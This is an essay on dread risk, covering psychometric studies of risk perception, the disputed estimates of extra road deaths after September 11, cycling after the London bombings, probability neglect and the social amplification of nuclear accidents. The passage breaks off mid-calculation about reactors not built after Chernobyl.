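# Dread risk: fear of catastrophic events and its costly side effects

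## What is dread risk, and does the evidence for it hold up?

In the psychology of risk, a dread risk is a danger that frightens people more than its death toll would suggest. The usual examples are plane crashes, terrorist attacks and nuclear accidents, in contrast to car crashes and diabetes, which kill far more people. Psychologists began to measure dread in the 1970s, when industrialists and regulators could not understand why the public strongly opposed some technologies but tolerated others that did more harm.

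Different groups disagree about which dangers are greatest. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, a chapter by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein from the early 1980s, compared how four groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first. Members of a business and professional club ranked it eighth, and experts ranked it twentieth, with motor vehicles first. But the experts ranked X-rays seventh, well above the League members, who ranked them 22nd.

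Ignorance of the numbers explains only part of this. *Rating the Risks*, a 1979 article by the same three psychologists, compared people's risk ratings with the best available estimates of annual deaths. Experts' ratings followed the death estimates so closely that they seemed to take "risk" to mean annual deaths, while lay people's ratings followed them only moderately. Yet lay people's own estimates of annual deaths were fairly close to the technical ones, so they must have had something more in mind when they rated "risk". For nuclear power, it was largely the possibility of a disastrous year. Almost 40 percent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. An official safety study of the time estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a one in two million chance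 of happening in a given year.

Researchers use "dread" in two senses. Paul Slovic uses "dread factor" for a pattern in how people rate many hazards. They tend to describe the same ones as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and frightening at gut level. The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who studied Americans' switch from planes to cars after September 11, uses "dread risk" for an unlikely event that kills many people at once. Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013) follow Gigerenzer's usage in *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks* and contrast such events with "continuous" risks like air pollution, which kill many people over a long period.

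The two senses of dread often apply to the same hazards, but not always. In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) had 75 Americans rate hazards on seven-point scales. Surgery scored 4.58 for gut-level dread, slightly above commercial aviation at 4.49, although surgery kills patients one at a time. Railways scored 5.08 for killing many people at once but only 2.47 for dread.

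### From ratings to factors

These numbers come from the psychometric paradigm, in which people rate many hazards on many qualities and researchers use statistics to find what drives the sense of risk. Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two colleagues established the method in 1978 with 76 participants from the League of Women Voters in Oregon. The participants rated 30 items, including bicycles, food colouring, handguns, smoking and nuclear power.

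Some participants judged each item's benefits to society, and others judged the risk of dying from it. They gave the lowest item on their list a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a risk score of 20 meant twice as risky as the lowest item. Everyone then said whether each activity's risk was acceptable, could acceptably be higher, or was too high, and if it was too high, how many times safer the activity would have to become. Finally, everyone rated all 30 items on nine qualities. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the procedure online in 2013, and their averages for two of the items illustrate the results.

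| Quality, with the ends of the seven-point scale | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary (1) to involuntary (7) | 5.08 | 3.04 |
| Immediate (1) to delayed (7) | 4.39 | 2.23 |
| Known (1) or not known (7) to those exposed | 3.59 | 2.14 |
| Known (1) or not known (7) to science | 2.47 | 2.15 |
| Uncontrollable (1) to controllable (7) | 2.19 | 4.41 |
| New (1) to old (7) | 3.73 | 5.70 |
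| Kills one at a time (1) or many at once (7) | 5.97 | 4.10 |
| Common (1) to dreaded (7) | 5.28 | 2.56 |
| Certain not to be fatal (1) to certain to be fatal (7) | 5.71 | 4.68 |

Raters gave nuclear power a perceived-risk score of 64 and motor vehicles a score of 50. They thought science understands the two about equally well. The two differed most in dread, followed by control and by how long the harm takes to appear. Nuclear power also scored nearly two points higher for killing many people at once.

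Researchers next average each rating over all the participants, which produces a grid of 30 activities by nine qualities. Many of the qualities are correlated. For instance, activities that people take on voluntarily also tend to look controllable and familiar. Factor analysis is a statistical method that replaces such overlapping qualities with a few composite scores, called factors, that keep most of the differences between activities. Each quality has a "loading" on each factor, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely the two move together. Researchers choose a name for each factor based on its loadings.

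Two factors accounted for 80 percent of the variation in the 1978 averages. The unknown factor covers risks that are new, delayed in effect, and poorly understood by science or by those exposed. The other became known as the dread factor, but Fischhoff's group first called it "severity", which fitted because likelihood of death loaded most heavily on it (0.91), ahead of dread (0.60) and catastrophe (0.55). Control loaded only weakly (−0.24), and dread and catastrophe loaded slightly more heavily on the unknown factor. The pattern is much clearer in the 2013 ratings, where dread loads on the dread factor at 0.90, control at −0.88, catastrophe at 0.85 and likelihood of death at 0.67. The original team's studies from the mid-1980s were already closer to this pattern. The familiar description of dread, with loss of control near its centre, therefore fits the later data better than the founding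 study.

Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), published in *Science*, brought the work to a wide scientific readership. The article was meant to help regulators anticipate how the public will respond to hazards. By then Slovic and colleagues had built a much larger map of hazards, using 18 qualities instead of nine. Nuclear reactors and radioactive waste rated high on both dread and the unknown. Nerve gas, large dams and commercial aviation were dreaded but well known. Microwave ovens and water chlorination seemed mysterious but not frightening, and bicycles and power mowers seemed neither.

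A hazard's position on the map predicted lay people's views of it, and the dread factor mattered most. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people judged it to be, the more they wanted its risk reduced, and the stricter the regulation they favoured. Experts' judgments were much less closely related to the map, and in the 1979 data they were unrelated to any of the nine qualities.

### What happened when others repeated the study

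People still rank hazards much as they did in 1978. Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited 83 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and dropped eight who were not reading the instructions. The remaining 75 put the 30 risks in an order that correlated 0.83 with the 1978 order, where 1 would be a perfect match. That is impressive given that the studies were 35 years apart, the newer one used a screen instead of paper, and its participants were a much more mixed group. Two factors again accounted for most of the variation, and the dread factor's share rose from 21 to 37 percent.

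One result that matters for policy did not replicate. In 1978, people wanted the biggest reductions in the risks they judged highest, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups of participants. In 2013, the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, yet participants on average judged that risk about acceptable. Those who had rated risks wanted motor vehicles to become nearly eight times safer, but nuclear power only two and a half times safer. If dread directly produced a demand for safety, they should have wanted the larger improvement for nuclear power.

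This result is weak evidence. The same participants wanted skiing to become twelve times safer, which is hard to reconcile with its modest risk score of 29, and the question had already proved difficult in a pilot. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that many of the risks have fallen since the 1970s and that people have grown used to them. They also warn that neither sample is large enough to compare the two sets of factors quantitatively. Still, the older work is cited to show that dreaded hazards attract calls for stricter control, and the nearest modern test did not find the link between perceived risk and the wish to reduce it.

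### Averages and individuals

A more basic worry is that almost all of this evidence comes from averages, which can show a pattern that is not true of any one person. Suppose three people agree completely on how dreadful three hazards are but disagree about how risky each one is.

| Invented ratings | Bicycles | Pesticides | Reactors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dread (all three agree) | 1 | 4 | 7 |
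| Ana's risk rating | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Ben's risk rating | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Carla's risk rating | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Average risk rating | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The average risk rating in the table rises in perfect step with dread, but no individual's ratings follow that pattern. Ana's ratings run in the reverse order, Ben rates pesticides as less risky than bicycles, and Carla rates pesticides as riskier than reactors. These differences cancel out in the average, which makes the pattern look like a law of psychology.

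When Slovic and colleagues averaged the answers of 95 lay people, dread correlated 0.68 with perceived risk across 30 hazards. They then took each hazard separately and checked whether the people who dreaded it more also thought it riskier. The mean correlation was 0.19, with 0.24 for nuclear power and 0.07 for bicycles. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that one rating accounts for in the other, so dread accounted for 46 percent of the variation in perceived risk in the averages but about 4 percent between individuals. The correlation between perceived risk and the wish to reduce it fell less, from 0.81 to 0.43.

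The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg later made this a central criticism of the paradigm. He argued that its qualities explain only a modest part of why individuals differ in their sense of risk, and that averaging had made it look far more powerful than it was. Slovic and colleagues had already answered much of this criticism. One person's ratings contain careless mistakes, and some people avoid the ends of a scale while others favor them. Averaging removes this noise along with the real disagreement. A correlation also cannot appear where everyone gives the same rating. In the invented table, all three people rate reactors 7 for dread, so dread cannot explain why Ben thinks reactors are riskier than Ana does, even if dread is what worries him. Slovic and colleagues also cited a survey about nuclear power by Gardner and others, who sought out people likely to disagree, including Sierra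 Club members, carwash attendants and nuclear engineers. Many of the expected relationships appeared across those 367 respondents.

This seems a good defence of a limited claim. The averages help explain why a society treats reactors differently from bicycles, but they do little to explain why one neighbour fears a reactor and another doesn't. Slovic and colleagues called the individual-level support "modest".

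Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, reached almost the same conclusion with 382 participants and 24 activities, nine of them new ones chosen to reflect concerns such as global warming and fake news. They confirmed the two factors in averaged data and found modest support for them among individuals. They also had every participant rate both risk and benefit, and found a very strong inverse relationship between the two at the individual level. The 1978 and 2013 studies had found little or no relationship between average perceived risk and average perceived benefit, but they could not have detected the individual pattern because separate groups supplied the two sets of ratings.

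The factors also shift when researchers look at one hazard at a time. In *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), researchers at SUNY Buffalo analysed Americans' views of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. In all four cases, catastrophic impact, dread and fatal consequences grouped together, and being unknown to the public grouped with being unknown to scientists. But lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor in two of the four. Control was also the quality that shifted most awkwardly between 1978 and 2013. The core of the dread factor is probably just many deaths, likely deaths and a gut reaction to them, which is narrower than its usual description.

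Participants rate only the qualities the researcher chooses, and a larger sample can't fix that. Slovic and colleagues mention a study in which Earle and Lindell asked open-ended questions about industrial hazards. No one spontaneously expressed concern for future generations, though people readily do when a questionnaire has a scale for it. A high dread rating also may not be the cause of a high risk rating, since someone who has already concluded that reactors are very dangerous will tend to report dreading them.

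### Why many deaths at once might frighten people more

Bodemer and colleagues list several possible reasons why people fear dread risks, in Gigerenzer's sense, more than continuous risks. People may feel they have no control over dread risks, or may not know how many lives continuous risks take. They may also judge how common a danger is by the cases that come to mind, and the news reports more plane crashes than strokes. Finally, natural selection may have prepared humans to fear such disasters, because for most of prehistory people lived in small groups, and a single disaster could kill everyone a person depended on.

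The idea about prehistory has had the most direct test. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero (2012), in *The Risks We Dread*, reasoned that if people fear losing their whole social circle, which rarely exceeds 100 to 200 active contacts, fear should rise as a death toll approaches that size and level off beyond it. They told participants that a disease, a factory accident or an earthquake would kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people in their town within a week, and asked how afraid they would be on a scale from 0 to 10. In one of the larger experiments, with 138 Spanish students, fear rose by 1.2 points between 10 and 100 deaths and did not rise between 100 and 1,000. Participants could tell the numbers apart, since their ratings kept rising when the question was about bare numbers or lost euros. In other experiments, people were asked how many deaths would bring them to maximum fear, and the median answer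 was 100.

The levelling-off looks real, although some of the nine experiments were tiny (two had 30 participants each, divided among three conditions). The evolutionary reading is shakier, because the size of a person's social circle barely correlated with the death toll they found most frightening (0.11). More importantly, the experiments varied how many people would die but not how quickly, since every scenario took place within a week. A proper test of Gigerenzer's category would compare 100 deaths in a day with 100 deaths over ten years.

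Bodemer and colleagues made that comparison by simulating populations on a computer. In the simulation, a sudden event killed a share of an age group at once, while a continuous risk killed the same number over ten years. They then counted the years of life the population lost, including those of children never born. The sudden event nearly always led to a greater loss, especially when it struck the young. They concluded that the stronger fear of such events is reasonable, although the simulation did not model fear. Part of the gap, however, is due to timing. Both risks began at the same moment, so the victims of the continuous risk lived up to ten years longer and had more time to have children.

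McNamara, Dall and Houston (2025), in *Scales of risk and adaptive 'dread'*, object that natural selection works on genes, not on the size of whole populations. They instead model the number of people who carry a gene that influences responses to risk. Between disasters, this number grows at a steady rate equal to births minus ordinary deaths. A disaster that kills a proportion p of the carriers multiplies their number by 1 − p. Because growth is multiplicative, the long-run rate depends on the logarithm of this factor, so one large loss reduces growth more than the same deaths spread over time. For example, a group that loses 60 percent of its members has to grow to two and a half times its remaining size to recover.

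From this McNamara and colleagues derive an exact exchange rate. For the growth of the gene, deaths in disasters count as if they were more numerous than they are, by a factor of

α = −ln(1 − p) / p

At p = 0.6 the factor is about 1.5, so selection would favour people who avoid such a disaster even if doing so causes up to one and a half times as many ordinary deaths. This gives the preparedness idea the precise mechanism it had lacked. But it is still a model, and it is uncertain whether early humans lived in groups isolated enough for it to apply.

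The formula also measures how far modern dread departs from anything selection could favor. At p = 0.01 the factor is 1.005, and for an accident that kills a few hundred people in a large country it is practically 1. McNamara and colleagues accept that avoiding planes today makes no evolutionary sense unless a person is flying with a substantial proportion of their close kin.

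## Did avoiding planes after September 11 cause extra road deaths?

On September 11, 2001, hijackers crashed four airliners in the United States and killed about 3,000 people. Many Americans then avoided flying for a while. Gigerenzer argued that some of them drove instead, and that this switch killed more people than had died on the planes. This case is the best-known example of the side effects of a dread risk, the harm caused by how people or governments respond to a feared event rather than by the event itself. Road deaths probably rose, but the switch from planes to cars cannot account for the number people usually quote.

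The argument is that Americans flew less, some of them drove instead (known as substitution), and the extra driving led to extra deaths. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, calls this the dread hypothesis. It relies on driving being much more dangerous than flying. He notes that driving 12 miles carries about the same risk of death as a nonstop flight from Boston to Los Angeles. *Flying and Driving after the September 11 Attacks*, an article in American Scientist, put the risk of driving the length of an average nonstop flight at about five in a million.

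### How Gigerenzer reached his numbers

In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, Gigerenzer (2004) estimated 353 extra road deaths from October to December 2001. Two years later he extended the count to a full year. His baseline was the average number of fatal crashes in each calendar month from 1996 to 2000, which ranged from about 2,500 in February to 3,500 in August. The first eight months of 2001 had exceeded this baseline by nine crashes a month, so he added nine to each month's figure.

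Against this baseline, there were 317 extra fatal crashes from October to December 2001 and 1,188 from January to September 2002, or 1,505 in all. Each fatal crash killed 1.06 people on average, which gives 1,595 deaths. That is six times the 256 people who, by his count, died on the four planes, but about half the total killed in the attacks, most of whom were on the ground.

The surplus averaged about 125 crashes a month. In the baseline years, the largest departure from the average was about 115 crashes in a typical month, so no single month after the attacks is very striking. All twelve months were above the baseline, which is stronger evidence. Gigerenzer reported no tests of statistical significance.

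### Did Americans drive more?

Americans flew less after the September 11 attacks. Air travel was 20 percent lower in October 2001 than a year earlier, 17 percent lower in November and 12 percent lower in December.

The second step is harder to check because nobody records how many people drive instead of flying, so Gigerenzer looked at total miles driven. From January to August 2001, Americans drove 0.9 percent more than in the same months of 2000, and from October to December they drove 2.8 percent more. On rural interstates, which carry much long-distance driving, growth rose from 1 percent to 5.2 percent.

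Whether 2.8 percent is a lot depends on the comparison. Su and four colleagues objected in 2009 that mileage had grown by an average of 2.91 percent a year since 1970, according to *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019). By that standard, the growth in driving after the attacks was normal, and the slow growth earlier in 2001, a recession year, was unusual. *Estimated Impacts of September 11th on US Travel* (2006), by the federal Bureau of Transportation Statistics, provides an intermediate baseline. The Bureau fitted a statistical model to monthly mileage from 1990 to August 2001 and used it to forecast growth of about 2.1 percent for October to December. Americans drove 5.4 billion miles more than forecast, a difference of 0.8 percent, which was within the forecast's margin of error.

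Gigerenzer also argued that the extra driving ended after a year, just when fatal crashes returned to normal, but most of it apparently continued. He compared each month with the same month a year earlier, which measures growth in mileage, and from October 2002 that earlier month already had raised mileage. If people had gone back to their old habits, mileage should have fallen below the previous year's level. Instead it rose by another 0.5 percent, and on rural interstates it fell by only 0.2 percent.

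The best evidence for the second step came in 2012, when Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer compared the 50 states and Washington, D.C. In the average state, monthly driving in the last three months of 2001 was 27.2 miles per inhabitant higher than a year earlier, compared with a usual increase of 9.9 miles for those months. They also noted that Su's group had tested for a rise in mileage with only nine data points, which gave the test a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size the group had estimated.

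Across states, closeness to New York, where stress after the attacks was greatest, only weakly predicted extra driving. Highway miles per inhabitant predicted it better, with a correlation of 0.45. This fits the idea that people drove instead of flying, since they could do so only if they had suitable roads and a car.

### Where did the extra deaths happen?

Sivak and Flannagan (2004), in *Consequences for road traffic fatalities of the reduction in flying*, found that the extra deaths did not occur mainly on long-distance highways, where they would be expected if people were driving instead of flying. The two University of Michigan researchers estimated 1,018 extra deaths in the last three months of 2001, almost three times Gigerenzer's figure. Local roads accounted for 45 percent of the increase, according to the university's *Roadway deaths up after 9/11 due largely to local driving* (2004).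 On rural interstates, mileage was 4 percent above the trend and deaths only 1 percent above it. Pedestrians and cyclists made up a disproportionate share of the extra deaths.

Sivak and Flannagan still attributed the deaths to people avoiding planes. Driver deaths had not risen any faster than passenger deaths, so they suggested that many people had replaced flights with family outings by car, which involve ordinary local driving. That is possible, but it is a looser claim than Gigerenzer's and harder to test.

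Their estimate of 1,018 extra deaths also depends heavily on the baseline. They projected the trend from the first eight months of 2000 and 2001, while Gigerenzer used a five-year average. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration counted 42,116 road deaths in 2001, only 171 more than in 2000. Without the extra deaths, the 2001 count would have been 41,098, the lowest since 1994. So their estimate is right only if 2001 was on course to be an unusually safe year.

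The economists Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon reached a similar total with a different method. Controlling for time trends, weather and road conditions, they estimated 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001, or 981 over three months. They thought the attacks might eventually account for as many as 2,300 driving deaths. Blalock told The Cornell Daily Sun (*Fear of Flying Leads to More Driving Deaths*, 2005) that only non-commercial driving deaths had increased. Bad weather or dangerous roads are therefore an unlikely cause, since they would have affected commercial vehicles too. The economists could attribute only about 185 of the 327 monthly deaths to extra mileage, so something else must have made each mile more dangerous.

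Su's group proposed that stress caused the extra deaths. They divided the country into three regions and found a significant increase in deaths only in the Northeast, where driving had not risen significantly. Fatal accidents involving drugs or alcohol also increased there, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)*. If this is right, many of the victims died because they or other drivers were shaken and drove badly, not because they had chosen to drive instead of fly. Similarly, in Israel, Stecklov and Goldstein found that fatal accident rates rose by 35 percent three days after terrorist attacks.

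The state data count against the idea that stress explains all the extra deaths. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer found that deaths rose in many states far from New York. A state's extra deaths were correlated with its extra mileage (0.42) but hardly with its distance from New York (−0.11). The correlation with mileage, however, accounts for only 18 percent of the differences in extra deaths between states. They also acknowledged a rise in deaths per mile, which more driving cannot explain. The rise averaged 4.2 percent, and was 10.7 percent in the Northeast, after falls in the same months of the two previous years.

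All of these studies use totals, which do not show whether the people who died had switched from flying to driving. The statistician Oliver Kuss raised this problem in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?* The ecological fallacy is the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from figures about groups. Suppose that everyone who gave up flying stayed at home, while people who never flew drove more and had more accidents. The national figures would show less flying, more driving and more deaths, as the dread hypothesis predicts, even though nobody had replaced a flight with a drive. To rule this out, researchers would need to know why the people in the crashes were on the road. The closest evidence is an analysis by Jonathan Baron, cited by Ayton and colleagues, which found that fatal accidents rose more among out-of-state drivers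 than among drivers in their home state, as one would expect if some of the extra driving was on long trips.

### How many deaths can substitution explain?

Official figures make it possible to put a rough ceiling on the deaths from substitution. The calculation does not come from any of the studies above. According to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Domestic Flights* table, and after converting its standard 30-day months to calendar months, passengers flew 125.5 billion miles in October to December 2000 and 104.7 billion in the same months of 2001. That leaves 20.8 billion unflown miles. In 2001, there were 1.52 road deaths for every 100 million miles that vehicles travelled. Now assume that people drove every unflown mile, each of them alone in a car:

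20.8 billion × 1.52 ÷ 100 million ≈ 316 deaths

Flying might also have grown without the attacks. The Bureau had forecast air travel at about 4 percent above the 2000 level, and using that forecast raises the ceiling to about 400 deaths.

| Estimate for October–December 2001 | Extra deaths | Most that substitution could explain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gigerenzer (2004) | 353 | 90 to 100 percent |
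| Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon | 981 | 32 to 40 percent |
| Sivak and Flannagan | 1,018 | 31 to 39 percent |

The ceiling is approximate because roads are less direct than flight paths. If driving made each journey a fifth longer, the higher figure would rise to about 475, which is still less than half of either of the two larger estimates. The ceiling also covers people who changed destination, such as a family that drove to a nearby lake instead of flying to Florida, as long as they drove no farther than they would have flown.

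Actual substitution must have been well below this limit. Before the attacks, half of all air trips were at least 1,000 miles each way, and another 30 percent were between 500 and 1,000 miles. Many people who cancelled such trips surely stayed at home, and others shared a car. If all 5.4 billion miles driven above the Bureau's forecast replaced flying, they would imply only about 80 deaths. Substitution alone could have caused more than 256 deaths by the end of December only if Americans drove between two-thirds and four-fifths of the miles they didn't fly, which seems very unlikely.

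Gigerenzer's estimate of 1,595 deaths for the whole year is harder to support. Even assuming that people drove every mile they didn't fly, the same calculation for October 2001 to September 2002 gives 53.8 billion unflown miles and about 820 deaths, or roughly 1,130 if flying would otherwise have grown by 4 percent. The timing doesn't fit either. The first three months had 39 percent of the year's unflown miles but only 21 percent of its extra crashes. The surplus of deaths was greatest in January and March 2002, but the shortfall in flying in March was about a third of October's, and Americans drove 2 billion fewer miles that month than the Bureau had forecast.

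Driving instead of flying probably caused some deaths, perhaps one or two hundred in the first three months, but it doesn't explain most of the excess deaths in the largest estimates. The rest of that excess could be due to stress, additional local driving for other reasons, or a baseline that was too low.

### Were people afraid, or just tired of queues?

Even the people who switched to driving may not have done so out of dread, since new airport checks after the attacks made flying slower and less pleasant. Simon told The Cornell Daily Sun that he and his colleagues could not distinguish "at all" between fear and "the hassle of security". Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer acknowledged the same difficulty.

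Delays matter most on short trips, where an extra hour at the airport can make driving quicker. The Bureau's household survey is consistent with this: trips of 100 to 249 miles each way fell from 5.1 percent of air trips before the attacks to 2.4 percent afterwards. But short trips are also the easiest for frightened people to make by car, and the survey covered different seasons before and after the attacks, so these figures don't show that delays caused the drop.

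Airport security measures also last longer than the public's fear of flying. Schneier (2013), in *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11*, quotes an estimate that airport delays and costs lead to 500 or more extra road deaths a year. If that is correct, the government's response to the attacks could eventually cause more deaths than the public's fear. The two problems call for different remedies, so Gigerenzer's proposal to tell people how safe flying is would do little to dissuade travellers who drive to avoid airport queues.

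Avoiding planes is also easier to call a mistake in hindsight. In the autumn of 2001, nobody knew whether more attacks would follow, and 14 weeks after September 11 a man tried to blow up another American airliner in flight. Ayton and colleagues point out that switching to cars would have looked more sensible if such attacks had continued. Flying's past safety record was a good guide only if the attacks had not changed the risk.

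### Madrid and London

Researchers also looked for this effect after later attacks on trains. On March 11, 2004, bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. López-Rousseau (2005), in *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk*, found that Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but that road traffic and fatal crashes also fell. He suggested that Spain had less of a car culture and that decades of terrorism had made Spaniards less easily alarmed.

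London had also lived through decades of bombings, yet people there do seem to have switched to a more dangerous form of transport, cycling. On July 7, 2005, four bombs killed 52 people on three underground trains and a bus. Ayton and colleagues used the trends of earlier years to predict underground travel, cycling and accidents. Over the nine months or so after the attacks, there were 7.1 percent fewer underground journeys than predicted and 10.6 percent more cyclists in a survey of main roads. In the second half of 2005, London had 1,604 cyclist casualties, 214 (15.4 percent) more than the predicted 1,390. Car casualties did not increase, which is unsurprising because only 11 percent of people who worked in the centre drove there.

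Airport-style security cannot explain this switch, because the underground did not introduce it. Disruption cannot explain it either, because full service had resumed by August 4. The evidence on casualties is weaker. Cyclist casualties were already slightly higher than predicted before the attacks, and the difference between the two halves of the year was only just statistically significant (p = 0.032).

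The 214 casualties include injuries as well as deaths, so they are not comparable with the American estimates. In 2004, London had about 153 deaths per billion bicycle trips and 9 per billion underground trips. Even if people had made all 55.6 million missing underground journeys by bicycle, the expected result would be about eight extra deaths, compared with the 52 people the bombs killed.

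## How does fear of an accident spread, and what has fear of nuclear power cost?

Frightened travellers can switch to driving or cycling, but most people can't avoid nuclear power in the same way, because governments and utilities decide which power stations to build and close. Fear of reactors therefore has side effects mainly when it changes those decisions. Probability neglect and the social amplification of risk help explain how it does so. The first concerns how individuals react to frightening outcomes, and the second concerns how the media, institutions and social groups then enlarge or shrink that reaction.

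### Probability neglect

In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that when people feel strongly about an outcome, they focus on how bad it would be and give little weight to how likely it is. This differs from overestimating a danger when examples of it come easily to mind. Someone who neglects probability may know that a plane crash is very unlikely and still refuse to fly.

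Sunstein's clearest evidence came from an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked people to imagine an experiment with some chance of a bad outcome and to say how much they would pay to avoid taking part. For some participants the bad outcome was losing $20, and for others it was a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The chance of the bad outcome also varied between groups.

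| Median payment to avoid | 1 percent chance | 99 percent chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| An electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The answers about money roughly matched the expected loss, which is $19.80 for a 99 percent chance of losing $20. For the shock, a chance 99 times as high raised the amount people said they would pay by less than 50 percent. But nobody paid or received a shock, and participants could not compare the two chances side by side. A shock also has no obvious price, so people may have just named a modest sum.

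Sunstein's own experiment used a more realistic danger, arsenic in drinking water. He asked 83 University of Chicago law students for the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk, with options from $0 to "$800 or more". The students were in four groups, two of which read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful".

| Average payment to eliminate the risk | Risk of 1 in 1,000,000 | Risk of 1 in 100,000 | Increase |
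| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain description | $71.25 | $194.44 | 173 percent |
| Gruesome description | $132.95 | $241.30 | 81 percent |

On the standard economic view, people should pay about ten times as much to remove ten times the risk, but neither pair of groups showed an increase close to that. Willingness to pay rose by a smaller percentage with the gruesome description, as Sunstein had predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant. The dollar increases were similar, at $123 and $108. Sunstein called the result "highly suggestive", which seems too strong.

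The experiment confirms that people respond weakly to differences between small probabilities, even when the risk isn't described in gruesome terms. Sunstein also cites Kunreuther and colleagues, who found that people would pay the same on average to insure against risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in ten million. Some of the apparent effect of dread may just be difficulty telling small probabilities apart.

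In a study that Sunstein describes, Peter Sandman and colleagues compared reactions to nuclear waste and to radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into houses. When the two carried the same risk, people felt much more threatened by the waste and were keener to act. The difference was practically as large as the effect of multiplying the risk by 4,000. Explaining how the risk compared with normal levels narrowed this difference, but it was still nearly as large as the effect of a 2,000-fold increase.

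### From an accident to a change of policy

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. It released so little radioactivity that experts expected no detectable health effects, yet the accident had enormous consequences for the nuclear industry. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues, 1988) used it to illustrate how a society can react strongly to an event that does little physical harm.

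Scientists, public agencies, journalists, campaigners and friends select, interpret and pass on information about an accident. Kasperson and colleagues compare them to the amplifier in a stereo, since each can strengthen or weaken the signal. Alarm tends to grow when coverage is heavy, when experts disagree, and when the story is dramatic or calls up powerful symbols such as mushroom clouds. During the Three Mile Island accident, there were reports that a hydrogen bubble could explode within two days and blow the head off the reactor. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New Nuclear Age* notes that *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near meltdown, had opened only days before the accident.

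People then consider what the event implies about the future. A train crash can kill many passengers without causing much wider concern, because people understand railways. After a small reactor accident, people may infer that the operators don't understand or control the technology, and that worse accidents will follow. They discuss these implications with others who share their outlook, attach values to them, and decide whether to tolerate the risk or protest.

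Those reactions affect the company first, then the rest of its industry, and then other countries and technologies. The accident at Three Mile Island devastated the utility that owned the plant and led to stricter regulation and stronger opposition to nuclear power. Operators around the world also shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks. Shutting down and restarting are by far the riskiest phases of operation, so the extra checks may have increased the danger they were meant to reduce.

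The framework's weakness is that almost any outcome fits it. Kasperson and colleagues allow for "attenuation" as well as amplification, and give public indifference to radon and smoking as examples. After the fact, a researcher can describe a strong reaction as amplification and a weak one as attenuation. Testing the theory would require predicting the size of a reaction beforehand and comparing it with a baseline, which is hard to define because Kasperson and colleagues deny that there is a "true" risk separate from the social response. The framework is more useful for suggesting what to investigate than for making predictions. They called it a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left open whether it would ever predict anything.

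### Is dread a mistake?

Sunstein thinks governments should not simply act on public fear. He wants institutions that direct attention to the largest risks, and he approves of courts that strike down regulations when an agency has not shown a significant risk. But he counts fear itself as a harm, so he would accept a safety measure that mainly reassures people if the reassurance is worth the cost.

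Slovic thinks lay people have a "rival rationality". They care about the number of deaths, but also about whether people consented to a risk and whether it falls on them unfairly. Kasperson and colleagues likewise object that multiplying probability by damage leaves out who suffers the damage, such as future generations or people who live beside a waste site.

The legal scholar Dan Kahan, with Slovic and two colleagues, developed this objection in a 2006 review of Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear*. They argued that people's fears tend to follow their values. Egalitarians worry more about industrial hazards such as nuclear power, and people who prize markets and individual freedom worry less. If experts overrule one side, they may be treating a disagreement about how society should work as a factual error. But if values influence what people believe about the facts, there is more reason to check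 those beliefs.

Sunstein accepts that fairness and suffering matter, but he doubts that they explain most of the disagreement between experts and the public. The experiments partly support both views. Consent and fairness could justify more concern about nuclear waste than about radon, because a company imposes the waste on its neighbours while nobody is to blame for the gas, but they cannot justify paying almost as much to avoid a 1 percent chance of a shock as to avoid a 99 percent chance of the same shock. None of these experiments measured how much opposition to nuclear power would remain if people took full account of the probabilities, which is what matters for policy.

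The alternatives to nuclear power have risks too, even when objections to nuclear power are well founded. Under the precautionary principle, society should avoid activities whose dangers it does not fully understand. Sunstein (2003) criticised this principle because inaction also creates risks. The main alternative to nuclear power has often been coal.

### After Chernobyl

On April 26, 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) estimate that the slowdown in nuclear construction after the accident has led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, because countries burned more fossil fuel. They call their July 2024 draft preliminary and warn readers not to take the figure literally.

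They began with the growth in the number of operating reactors in 34 countries. After Chernobyl, it was lower by 0.301 reactors per country per year. Over 38 years, that comes to:

0.301 × 34 × 38 ≈ 389 missing reactors

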